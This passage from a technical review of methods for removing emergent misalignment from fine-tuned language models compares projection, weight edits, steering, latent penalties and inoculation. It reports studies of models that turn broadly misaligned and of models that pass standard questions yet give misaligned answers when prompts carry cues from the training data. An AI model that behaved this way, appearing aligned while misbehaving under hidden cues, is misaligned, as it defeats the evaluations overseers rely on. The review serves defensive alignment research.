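| Model | Direction added | Onset dose | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
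| Original | Persona direction | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona direction | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Re-extracted persona direction | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random direction | Not reached | 1.1 |

The behaviour returned at the same dose in the edited model, and the margin rose slightly faster than before. About 97% of the re-extracted subspace lay inside the one Nadaf had tried to clear. No training took place after the edit, so Nadaf's description of the subspace as having "re-formed" is inaccurate. The other matrices, including all those in the first 17 layers, could still write into the subspace.

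The test shows whether a direction can still affect a model's behavior, but it is a strange standard for a repair. Editing a matrix limits only what that matrix writes. The test adds the direction separately, and the later layers process it as usual, so even an edit equivalent to ablation at every layer could fail. A perfect repair that restored the model's original weights would also fail, because the original model responds at a dose of 0.15 too. To pass, an edit would have to make the model harder to misalign than it was before the harmful fine-tuning.

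Nadaf also tried a trigger prompt on the edited model without adding any direction. The margin crossed the onset threshold according to the main text but not according to the appendix, so this result can't support either conclusion.

All three edits apply a subspace found in the activations directly to the weights, so their failure is weak evidence about other ways of choosing what to edit. Nadaf found a more promising target, an eight-dimensional subspace that the misaligned models' weight changes do write to heavily. It held 17.1% of the squared size of the weight change in a new fine-tune, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. Nadaf has not tried removing it from a finished model. Another option would be to calculate which weight changes most affect the activations along the persona directions, directly or indirectly, and reverse those.

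### The missing test of LEACE

The ablations and weight edits in these studies all use orthogonal projection. A search of papers from June 2025 onwards found none that fits LEACE or a nonlinear eraser to emergent misalignment and then tests both what a probe can recover and how the model behaves. The nearest match, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), applies LEACE to language models, but it targets whether content is political.

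At a single layer, LEACE would not hide misalignment from linear probes any better than projecting out the model's own difference in means. Its possible advantage is a smaller edit, which could help most when erasing at every layer. Drake and Eberstadt reached their lowest misalignment rate by ablating at every layer, but this reduced coherence. When used to erase parts of speech at every layer, LEACE damaged text prediction much less than orthogonal projection did. If the same is true of misalignment, LEACE might provide most of the benefit of all-layer ablation while keeping the model usable.

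LEACE could also leave more misalignment behind, because it keeps the part of the component that other features predict and centres the result on the average of the fitting data. An operator would therefore want to fit it on mostly aligned answers.

A direct test would be to fit each eraser on answers to some questions and evaluate it on answers to others. New linear and nonlinear probes, trained on the erased activations of prewritten answers, would measure what information remains. Sampling new answers with the erasure applied would show whether the model still uses that information. If misaligned answers persisted after LEACE was applied at every layer but disappeared after nonlinear erasure, and the answers stayed coherent, the leading explanation for what projection misses would be that the model uses the information nonlinearly.

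## Erasing the directions during fine-tuning

Projecting out misalignment directions works better during fine-tuning than afterwards. In Nadaf's experiments, projecting out the persona subspace throughout training prevented all of the misalignment, while projecting it out of a finished model removed only about a third. In another model, a penalty on selected features prevented nearly as much. But steering a model away from a misalignment direction during training can make the finished model more misaligned, so steering is not interchangeable with these methods.

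### How training-time projection works

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's error on some examples, and a backward pass, which computes how a small change to each weight would alter that error. At each chosen layer, the projection replaces the activation h with

h' = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The next layer receives no component in the subspace, so changing that component cannot reduce the error. The same is true in the backward pass. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to h', the gradient with respect to h is g − QQᵀg, which has no component in the subspace either. Earlier layers therefore get no signal through that layer to move activations along the erased directions.

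Suppose the error is (3a + b − 1)², where a is the activation's component along a misalignment direction and b is its component along a direction that only affects code. Both start at 0. Ordinary gradient descent raises a three times as fast as b and stops at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If a projection hides a from the later layers, only b can reduce the error, so training raises b to 1 and leaves a at 0. The projection can then be removed without increasing the error, because 3a + b is still 1, and the activations have not moved along the misalignment direction.

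In a real network, the same weights affect many directions, so a change that raises b may also shift a, and training does not correct this because a has no effect on the error. If a was not zero in the original model, switching off the projection also restores a component that the later layers did not receive during training. Showing what the weights have learned therefore requires a test with the projection off. The method also depends on the model having another way to learn the task, since the model in the example would learn nothing without b.

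### Projecting out the persona subspace

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting out the persona subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30. The subspace came from the original model, so the method did not require an earlier misaligned model. Nadaf turned the projection off for evaluation.

| Subspace projected out during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
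| Random subspace of equal rank | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Persona subspace, made orthogonal to the assistant direction | 0.0% |

The first three rates are averages over 83 groups of questions, based on 2,100 answers from three training runs. The ordinary model's misalignment rate had already reached 30.0% a quarter of the way through training, while the rate for the model trained with the projection was zero at every checkpoint. After training on dangerous sports advice, 25.9% of answers were misaligned without the projection and none were misaligned with it.

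The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's ordinary assistant character (average cosine 0.565), so the projection might have worked by disrupting that character instead of blocking a harmful one. To test this, Nadaf removed the overlap from the subspace and repeated the training (last row of the table). The model again gave no misaligned answers, and its average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Disrupting the assistant character therefore does not explain why the projection prevented misalignment.

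The random control is less convincing because it uses a single random subspace, which holds a much smaller share of the activations than the persona subspace. It is also unclear how selective the projection is, since the model did not learn to give bad financial advice either. The projection may have blocked learning from the fine-tuning data altogether, instead of limiting what the model learned to bad financial advice.

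Even so, projection during training worked far better than applying the same projection to a finished model. One likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning spreads the change over several routes, some of which the projection does not cover. Projection from the first training step changes which routes the model learns.

### The same projection on weight gradients

Nadaf also tried to keep the weights from learning to write into the persona subspace. In LoRA's addition to a weight matrix, BA, the matrix B determines which directions the addition can write to. At each step, this experiment filtered the gradient of B:

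∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

Here U spans the persona directions from all three layers, up to 12 in total. The filter had no effect on misalignment. Models trained with it gave 26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% for models trained without it.

Projecting the activations removes the subspace from the next layer's input, whichever matrix wrote to it. Filtering the gradient only stops the adapted matrices from learning to write to the subspace directly, and direct writing accounts for just 0.3% of the weight change in a misaligned model. As with the edits to finished weights, the model can still write to the subspace indirectly.

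When Nadaf instead kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned. Writing directly into the subspace can therefore cause misalignment, but ordinary fine-tuning can cause it without doing so. The activation and gradient experiments aren't exactly comparable, because the activation experiments adapted seven types of weight matrix and the gradient experiments only two. However, their unfiltered models had almost the same misalignment rate.

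A better choice of weight directions helped only slightly. Nadaf prevented a new fine-tune from writing into the eight-dimensional subspace that holds much more of misaligned models' weight changes. The log-probability margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. Both reductions are small, since fine-tuning on insecure code raised the margin by 37 to 40 nats in another of Nadaf's experiments. The misalignment rate fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with about 700 answers per model.

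### Projection and inoculation on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on the original insecure-code data and projected out a single direction in a band of late layers during training. They took the direction from the answers of models already misaligned by the same data. For comparison, they also tested inoculation, which changes the training prompts and involves no erasure. They turned both interventions off for evaluation. The table gives misaligned answers as a share of all 800 answers per run.

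| Intervention during training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.12% | 5.50% |
| Random direction projected out | 4.38% | 4.50% | 6.00% |
| Misalignment direction projected out | 1.62% | 0.75% | 1.12% |
| Inoculation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Projecting out the misalignment direction prevented about three quarters of the misalignment, while projecting out a random direction prevented almost none. The difference remains when only coherent prose answers are counted. In the first run, 2.0% of these answers were misaligned when the misalignment direction was projected out, compared with 5.1% for the random direction. The gap was larger in the other two runs.

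Unlike erasing Nadaf's subspace, erasing this direction did not prevent all the misalignment. The projection removed only one direction, and only in late layers, so the model could still use it in other layers. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the direction came from answers to the same eight questions used for evaluation.

The method is a version of concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, the original method finds candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which data vary most. It projects the chosen directions out during fine-tuning and removes the projection before evaluation. With directions from principal component analysis, it reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold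 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

Nadaf points out that concept ablation fine-tuning needs an already misaligned model to find the directions. A developer would have to fine-tune once to find them, then again with them erased, whereas the persona subspace is available from the start. Drake and Eberstadt's direction also requires a misaligned model, but finding it takes only a difference in means, without interpreting many candidates.

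Inoculation does not require a direction. Drake and Eberstadt added a statement to each training prompt that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate security exercise. This gives the assistant an innocent reason for its answer, as in the educational control of the original experiment. They left the statement out of the test prompts. Inoculation reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% in the first run, and activations barely moved along the misalignment direction. In the base model, which had no instruction tuning, it reduced misalignment from 4.3% to 1.0%.

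Nadaf found a related effect at the first training step. An inoculating prompt made that step push the model less towards misaligned answers, while a scrambled text of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. The experiment did not continue to the end of training.

On insecure code, changing the prompt was simpler than erasing a direction and worked better. But a model with a misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions can still be misaligned under other prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with their educational models.

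### A penalty on 20 latents

Instead of deleting directions, one can discourage fine-tuning from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, do this with sparse autoencoder latents. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. They choose 20 latents in three stages, using the same 44 prompts as Wang and colleagues:

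1. They compare the original model with one misaligned by bad financial advice, and keep the 250 latents whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most.
2. They steer the original model along each latent's direction to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it improves. The 40 latents with the strongest combined effect in each group go forward.
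3. They adjust the steering strength for each remaining latent so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent. From the latents that can both cause and reduce misalignment, they select the 20 that reduce it most.

Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model, with an added penalty:

total loss = training loss + λ · mean[ Σ₊ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ₋ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

For each latent, z is its activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same token. The first sum covers latents whose activations rose in the misaligned model, and the second covers those whose activations fell. The mean is over the tokens of the training answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a latent in the first sum has an activation of 2 in the original model, raising it to 5 adds 9 to the sum, while lowering it to 1 adds nothing.

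This method penalizes increases in the latents' activations but doesn't erase the latents. They keep their original activations, which later layers can still use. A linear probe may therefore still detect the concept, so the method does not provide linear guardedness. Small increases also remain possible, because their squared penalty is tiny and they may reduce the training loss by more. However, the penalty applies only during training and doesn't alter activations in the forward pass, so the model runs the same way in training and in use.

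At λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the same 20 latents for every domain, though they had found them using only financial advice. The 29 test prompts did not overlap with the 44 used to choose the latents. Judges rated the severity of misalignment from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned, so the misalignment rates are not comparable with those in the other experiments.

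Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest activation changes reduced it only partly. Randomly swapping which latents the penalty held down and which it held up also weakened the effect. Steering tests therefore found latents that comparing activations alone would have missed.

The number of latents mattered too. Misalignment fell sharply once the penalty covered about 13 latents, but the three latents added just before that point had little effect on their own. Covering many latents may explain why this penalty worked when an earlier one, on a single trait direction, didn't. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found the earlier penalty failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

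A penalty at layer 20 can't directly stop later layers from learning to bring the misalignment back. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after 20, a strong penalty lowered misalignment on the financial data from 38% to 3%, with little increase in incoherent answers. The main results come from a single pass through the training data, and misalignment gradually returned when training continued.

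### Comparing the penalty with other methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with four other methods:

- **Inoculation prompting** explicitly asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts.
- **Preventative steering**, a method from Chen and colleagues, adds a misalignment direction to the activations during training.
- **Inference-time steering** leaves training unchanged and pushes the finished model away from misalignment while it answers.
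- **KL regularisation** penalises differences between the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models.

Of these methods, only inference-time steering must stay on during evaluation. When the methods preserved the narrow task to a similar degree, the penalty on latents reduced misalignment more than any of the four, averaged over the six domains. The paper plots this result but doesn't give the underlying numbers.

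The narrow task here is giving bad advice, which puts inoculation at a disadvantage. Inoculation teaches a model to give bad advice when the prompt asks for it, so the model may stop giving it when the prompt doesn't. This counts against inoculation in the comparison, although many developers would welcome it. KL regularisation discourages every change in the model's output, including those needed for the narrow task, while the penalty on latents targets only 20 features.

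The comparison does not include projection. A direct test would project out the same 20 directions during training and measure the result on the same prompts. Without that test, it is unclear whether deleting the directions is better than only stopping them from growing stronger.

### Why steering away can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt also tried subtracting a misalignment direction from the activations during training. The direction came from an earlier misaligned model. They fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting the direction, then stopped subtracting it before evaluation. The subtraction made the finished models more misaligned. The table gives shares of all answers, averaged over three training runs.

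| Model | No steering | Away from the misalignment direction | Along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The increase appeared in every run at both sizes. Random steering of equal strength never raised misalignment above the run's baseline, so the increase is specific to the direction.

A simple explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the original model's activations average 5 along the misalignment direction, and the later layers must receive 9 to reproduce the bad advice. If the steering subtracts 4 during training, the earlier layers can learn to produce 13, so the later layers still receive 9. Once the steering is off, the later layers receive 13. The table shows what the same reasoning predicts for the other operations.

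| Operation during training | Component the later layers receive in training | Component after the operation ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| Steering away by 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Preventative steering by 4 | 9 | 5 |
| One-sided penalty | Between 5 and 9 | Between 5 and 9 |
| Projection | 0 | About 5 |

Preventative steering works in reverse. It supplies the extra 4, so training does not push the earlier layers to learn it. The model can compensate for both kinds of steering but not for projection, because the later layers receive 0 whether the earlier layers produce 5 or 13. Subtracting a direction during training can therefore have the opposite effect from projecting it out.

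This arithmetic is too simple to predict the size of the effect. In the first run at 7B, misalignment rose with steering strength, from 24.0% to 37.8% and then 51.2%. But at 32B, it was 33.5% at the weaker setting and 31.3% at the stronger one.

### Testing the shortcut explanation

Drake and Eberstadt also think that training compensates for the steering, but argue that the outcome depends on the data. In their account, the misalignment direction is a shortcut for learning insecure code, especially when LoRA limits how much the weights can change. If training blocks the shortcut, the model learns the coding task another way. Because bad medical advice is openly harmful, the solution the model learns is spread across many directions, including this one, and training compensates for steering against it. They conclude that removing the direction suits covert data such as insecure code but can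 be counterproductive for overtly harmful data.

Some evidence supports the shortcut idea. A higher LoRA rank gives the model more room to learn the task separately, and misalignment from insecure code fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as the rank rose from 1 to 64. However, this ordering reversed at a lower learning rate, where the rank-1 model hardly learned the task.

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the training loss changes when they add a little of the misalignment direction to the activations. A negative slope means that adding it makes the training answers easier to predict. In the original 32B model, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code and about zero for a random direction. The slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as large, even though training on secure code causes almost no misalignment. Most of the apparent shortcut therefore isn't specific to harmful data.

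After full fine-tuning, the size of the slope put four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates:

| Training data | Size of slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four datasets had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the right order by luck. The slopes were also measured after training. A model that has learned to use the misalignment direction will depend on it more, so the slopes may reflect the misalignment instead of explaining it. At 7B, the slope after medical training was only 0.013, although about 24% of that model's answers were misaligned. Slopes at different model sizes aren't directly comparable, but this one gives little support to the idea that the solution learned in medical training relies heavily on the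 direction.

The larger problem is that the two main experiments differ in method as well as data. The insecure-code experiment used projection, LoRA and late layers, while the medical experiment used steering, full fine-tuning and middle layers. Any of these differences could explain why one intervention reduced misalignment and the other increased it. Nadaf's results suggest that the type of operation matters more than whether the data are overtly harmful, because projection prevented all measured misalignment from training on financial and sports advice, both of which Drake and Eberstadt classify as overtly harmful.

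Another of Drake and Eberstadt's results fits the simpler explanation. They steered models towards the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, then switched the steering off before testing. The 32B model gave 0.50% misaligned answers, the same as without steering. They take this as evidence that pushing a model along the direction during training can't make it broadly misaligned. But this is the same operation as preventative steering, which should reduce a trait in the finished model. The rate without steering was already so close to zero that the test couldn't have detected a reduction.

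Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One would project the misalignment direction out during full fine-tuning on medical advice, and the other would steer away from it during LoRA training on insecure code. If the data determine the outcome, projection should either fail to reduce misalignment on the medical advice or increase it, and steering away should reduce misalignment on the code. If the operation determines the outcome, projection should reduce misalignment in both cases, and steering away should increase it.

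## Whether the misalignment returns under further training or new prompts

Misalignment that an intervention has suppressed can return. A penalty on selected latents lost much of its effect by the second pass through the training data, probably because the model came to use other directions at the same layer. Projection stayed effective through a second pass, but only in a single run and with the projection on throughout training. Several repair methods that do not use erasure produce models that pass the standard questions but give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the training data. The main study of that effect did not test erasure, so it is unclear whether models repaired by erasure would do the same.

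### Longer training under the penalty

During the first epoch, or pass through the training data, the penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu placed on 20 latents at layer 20 prevented most of the misalignment. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice for more epochs with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to held-out test prompts were misaligned, compared with about 40% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

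The paper plots the longer runs for several penalty strengths but reports a number only for λ = 3,000. The 93% average reduction in the main experiments came from a penalty more than four times as strong. The longer runs also held the learning rate at half the usual starting value, while the one-epoch runs lowered it steadily to zero. Each extra epoch could therefore change the weights about as much as a full one-epoch run.

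The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model became misaligned again without strengthening the 20 latents much. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

1. Fine-tuning changed what each latent represents, so the penalty no longer targeted the features that cause misalignment.
2. The 20 latents covered too little of layer 20, and earlier layers learned to represent misalignment along other directions there.
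3. Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty does not affect, learned to rebuild the misalignment from what layer 20 still passed on.

### Why incomplete coverage is the likeliest explanation

To check whether the latents had drifted, Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured how well the sparse autoencoder reconstructed layer-20 activations as training continued, and found that the reconstructions stayed accurate. This is weak evidence against drift, because an autoencoder can still reconstruct activations well overall even if a few of its latents have changed their role. A stronger check would be to steer the newly misaligned model along the original 20 directions and see whether they still affect its answers. They instead reused the steering scores from before the longer training.

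When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers (21 to 32) at their original weights, misalignment still returned. Changes to those layers are therefore not necessary for misalignment to return, although they may contribute when training allows them.

The next experiments used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the model with 32% misaligned answers and, at every token it generated, replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's activation for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, although the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. Changes in the later layers alone therefore can't produce the misalignment. But because the patch replaces the whole activation, the result doesn't show which directions matter or whether fine-tuning also changed how the later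 layers use them.

A second experiment patched only the prompt tokens, in one layer at a time, and then let the model answer normally. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones, which also suggests that the misalignment starts early in the network. However, an earlier patch changes the prompt activations in more of the layers that follow, which could explain part of the pattern.

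The most direct evidence that the original set of 20 latents was incomplete comes from repeating the search on the newly misaligned model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found 20 new latents at layer 20 that could still induce misalignment in the original model or reduce it in the misaligned one. These two effects added up to an average of 14 percentage points per latent, compared with 24 for the original 20. When the researchers penalised 100 latents drawn from both searches, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training. This supports the claim that 20 latents were too few, but it doesn't show that the new latents were better than others, because larger sets also worked better in the one-epoch experiments, wherever the latents came from.

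A penalty at the final layer gives some further support. There is no later layer to bypass it, yet it worked much worse than the penalty at layer 20. Part of the difference may be due to the final layer's autoencoder, which came from a version of Llama without instruction tuning.

Incomplete coverage is therefore the best-supported explanation. It is also unsurprising, because 20 latents span at most 20 of the space's 4,096 dimensions, and other experiments have found many directions that can each make a model misaligned.

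### Projection through a second epoch

Nadaf contrasts this failure with a repeat of the training on risky financial advice, run for two epochs with the persona subspace projected out. When the projection was turned off for evaluation, the misalignment rate averaged 0.024% over 83 groups of questions, compared with 25.3% after two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

The 0.024% seems to come from a single misaligned answer. Nadaf sampled 700 answers, 50 for each of the eight standard questions and 4 for each of the other prompts. One misaligned answer to a standard question gives that question a rate of 1/50, and averaging over all 83 prompts gives 1/(50 × 83), or 0.024%.

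This result does not show that projection is generally more durable than a penalty. The two experiments used different models and judges, and Nadaf's projection covered three layers while the penalty covered one. More importantly, the penalised model still learned to give bad financial advice, but the projected model did not, even after two epochs. If projection prevents the model from learning to give bad financial advice, then even after a second epoch it has no narrow behaviour to generalise into broad misalignment.

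A second epoch with the projection on is also a mild test, because it repeats the conditions that worked the first time. A harder test would be to switch the projection off and continue training on the same harmful data. Nadaf planned to build a version into the weights that would withstand deliberate harmful fine-tuning, but did not attempt it because earlier experiments had failed to find a direction that could be removed selectively.

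### Prompts that resemble the training data

Misalignment can also return without further training. Dubiński and colleagues call a model conditionally misaligned if it behaves well on ordinary prompts but misbehaves when a prompt contains cues from its training data. They tested three repairs: diluting the harmful data with benign data, fine-tuning on benign data afterwards, and inoculation.

In the main experiments on the first two repairs, the harmful data was insecure code and the benign data was ordinary helpful conversation. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight standard questions both as usual and with a system prompt that required the answer as a Python string. They sampled 100 answers per question from each model and averaged over three training runs.

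| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4o | About 0.1% | 0.41% |

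GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt. The diluted models probably behave this way because the benign conversations look so different from the coding data. Benign conversation trains the model to behave well in ordinary chat, which the standard questions resemble, but it doesn't undo what the model learned in coding contexts.

Even a change of topic can be the cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

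Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The model later gave misaligned answers even under harmless system prompts, including one that described it as a truth-seeking AI. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

They also trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. With that prompt in place, 21.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself.

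### Whether a cue could defeat erasure

Dubiński and colleagues did not test any form of erasure, and their findings may not carry over to it. Projection during training adds no benign conversations that could teach a model to behave differently in different contexts, and no special prompt that could later act as a trigger.

The risk of misalignment returning is probably greatest in models that keep the narrow behaviour. The penalised Llama model still gave bad financial advice, and Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt's model kept its narrow coding skill after they projected out a direction during training. Both experiments measured misalignment on questions unrelated to the training data, so a financial question or a coding template might reveal misalignment that the experiments missed.

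Ablation in a finished model acts on every prompt, but it removes only the directions it was fitted to remove. For example, when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, the misalignment direction changed so much that removing the original direction would leave 79% of the new one's squared length. An eraser fitted to ordinary answers might therefore miss much of the misalignment that a coding template brings out.

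Nadaf tested the weight-edited model with a trigger prompt, but the results are contradictory and don't settle whether misalignment returns. Nadaf interprets the test as a sign that suppressed misalignment can reappear when a trigger is present, but doesn't report the size of the effect. Even a clear increase in the margin would be hard to interpret, because the edited model had never undergone harmful fine-tuning and Nadaf doesn't report testing the unedited model with the same prompt. The unedited model might react just as strongly.

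### Benign fine-tuning as the standard to beat

A developer can also repair a misaligned model with more training, as Wang and colleagues did with 200 benign examples, so erasure is worth using only if it works better or takes fewer resources. Nadaf notes that they repaired only one model, using two datasets and no repeated runs. Nadaf also reports that Wang and colleagues thought repair data from an unrelated domain mainly suppressed the misalignment rather than reversing it.

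The results of Dubiński and colleagues are more encouraging about benign fine-tuning than their emphasis on hidden misalignment might suggest. After fine-tuning on 10,000 benign examples, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400, and these were concentrated in two of the eight questions. Under the same coding prompt, the GPT-4o models in the table that were trained on a mix of harmful and benign data exceeded 20%. Benign data therefore seems to work much better when it comes after the harmful data than when it is mixed in, although the amounts of data also differed.

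Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues got the same result by adding 100 benign examples to the training data as by ablating concepts during fine-tuning. This comparison favours dilution over erasure. But because adding benign examples is a form of dilution, the two methods may be equally good only on prompts without a cue.

Benign fine-tuning does not seem to protect a model against later harmful training. Nadaf describes an experiment by Rao and colleagues (2026), who alternated harmful and benign fine-tuning. Models repaired by the benign fine-tuning at first seemed to resist a second round of harmful data. The resistance disappeared when the benign training answers were as long as the harmful ones, so it was probably a side effect of answer length.

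### Relearning tests from knowledge erasure

Researchers who remove factual knowledge from models often test whether further training brings it back. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from the weights of two small models. They then fine-tuned each edited model on a small set of paragraphs about the erased concept and measured its accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered 84.4% of the questions correctly before erasure.

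| Erasure method | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the concept towards random vectors, and CRISP trains the model to suppress sparse autoencoder latents that respond to the concept. SNMF finds concept-related directions in MLP activations and removes them from the weights. All three edit only MLP layers. Suslik and colleagues' method, EMBER, also edits the token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the model's input. It decomposes the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share and subtracts the features related to the concept.

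Accuracy immediately after erasure was a poor predictor of how well the erasure would withstand relearning. RMU brought accuracy slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but relearning restored it to 70%. SNMF with EMBER left accuracy slightly higher than RMU did, but relearning added only 6 points.

Incomplete coverage seems to be part of the problem here too, since RMU and CRISP became more durable when EMBER also edited the embeddings. An eraser that removes misalignment from only a few middle layers could fail for the same reason. Editing embeddings is unlikely to solve this for misalignment, which affects answers on almost any topic and has no obvious vocabulary. Knowledge about Harry Potter, by contrast, is tied to particular tokens, such as "Hogwarts", and EMBER edited at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama.

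Misalignment that appears after more harmful training doesn't prove that the erasure left anything behind, because harmful fine-tuning makes an ordinary model misaligned too. A useful test is to train the erased model and the original model on the same data for the same number of steps. If the erased model becomes misaligned faster, some trace of the earlier training probably survived.

A small study of deception shows why this control matters. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) describes repeated attempts to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko deleted up to 50 sparse autoencoder features that responded strongly to deceptive statements, then fine-tuned the model on such statements for five epochs. A score for deceptive capability fell after each deletion and recovered during each round of training. Over the ten cycles, the model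 also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 41.5 to 56.5.

Kapelko concludes that deception is spread throughout the model and regenerates after ablation. But the fine-tuning taught the model to produce deceptive statements, so the deception score might have recovered even if each ablation had been complete. That score measures how features respond to deceptive text, not how often the model deceives, and the study has no control that ablates random features. Perplexity rose mainly during the fine-tuning, which might have damaged the model even without ablation.

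Kapelko's study suggests that feature drift can be a problem. When Kapelko kept blocking the same features after fine-tuning, perplexity reached 120, apparently because those features no longer represented the same things. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found no sign of drift in a model about a hundred times larger, but they only checked indirectly.

### Tests for a claim of robust removal

To show that an erasure method removes misalignment durably, an experimenter would have to switch off anything used only during training and then run several tests:

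1. Fine-tune the repaired model on the original harmful data, and separately on a different harmful dataset, for several epochs. It should not become misaligned faster than the original model does on the same data.
2. Fine-tune it on harmless data, as a customer might. Its misalignment rate should stay as low as that of an ordinary model after the same training.
3. Ask the standard questions with cues from the harmful data, such as a coding template or a change of topic. If the repair used an inoculating prompt, the cues should include that prompt and its opposite. The original model should receive the same prompts, to show how much of any effect comes from the prompts themselves.
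4. If misalignment returns, search again for directions that cause it. New directions at the same layer would point to incomplete coverage, which a larger eraser might fix.
5. Put a model repaired by benign fine-tuning through the same tests. Erasure that does worse than a few hundred benign examples would be hard to justify, unless the developer can't retrain the model.

Detecting rare failures also requires many samples. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned under the right cue, an experimenter needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Experimenters should report results for each question separately, because an average over many questions can hide a problem that affects only one or two.

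## What erasure costs in tasks, coherence and range

Projecting out the persona subspace during training prevented all the misalignment Nadaf measured, but the model also failed to learn its narrow task. A penalty on selected latents mostly preserved the narrow task and made answers slightly less coherent. In both cases the narrow task was giving bad advice, so these results provide little evidence about whether the models can still do useful work. Researchers have tested general ability least. Ordinary benchmarks can also miss other losses, such as a model no longer following its system prompt.

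The table lists the main measurements. The in-character margin shows how strongly a model favors writing as a bad character over refusing when prompted to play one. The studies use different models, questions and scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Intervention | Measure | Without it | With it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Persona subspace projected out during training | Rate of bad financial advice | 0.902 | 0.000 | 0.894 |
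| Nadaf | Same | Mean coherence score | 85.9 | 96.3 | – |
| Nadaf | Persona subspace filtered out of weight gradients | Rate of bad financial advice | 0.801 | 0.819 | – |
| Nadaf | Weight changes kept out of an eight-dimensional subspace | In-character margin | 9.31 nats | 3.50 nats | 9.56 nats |
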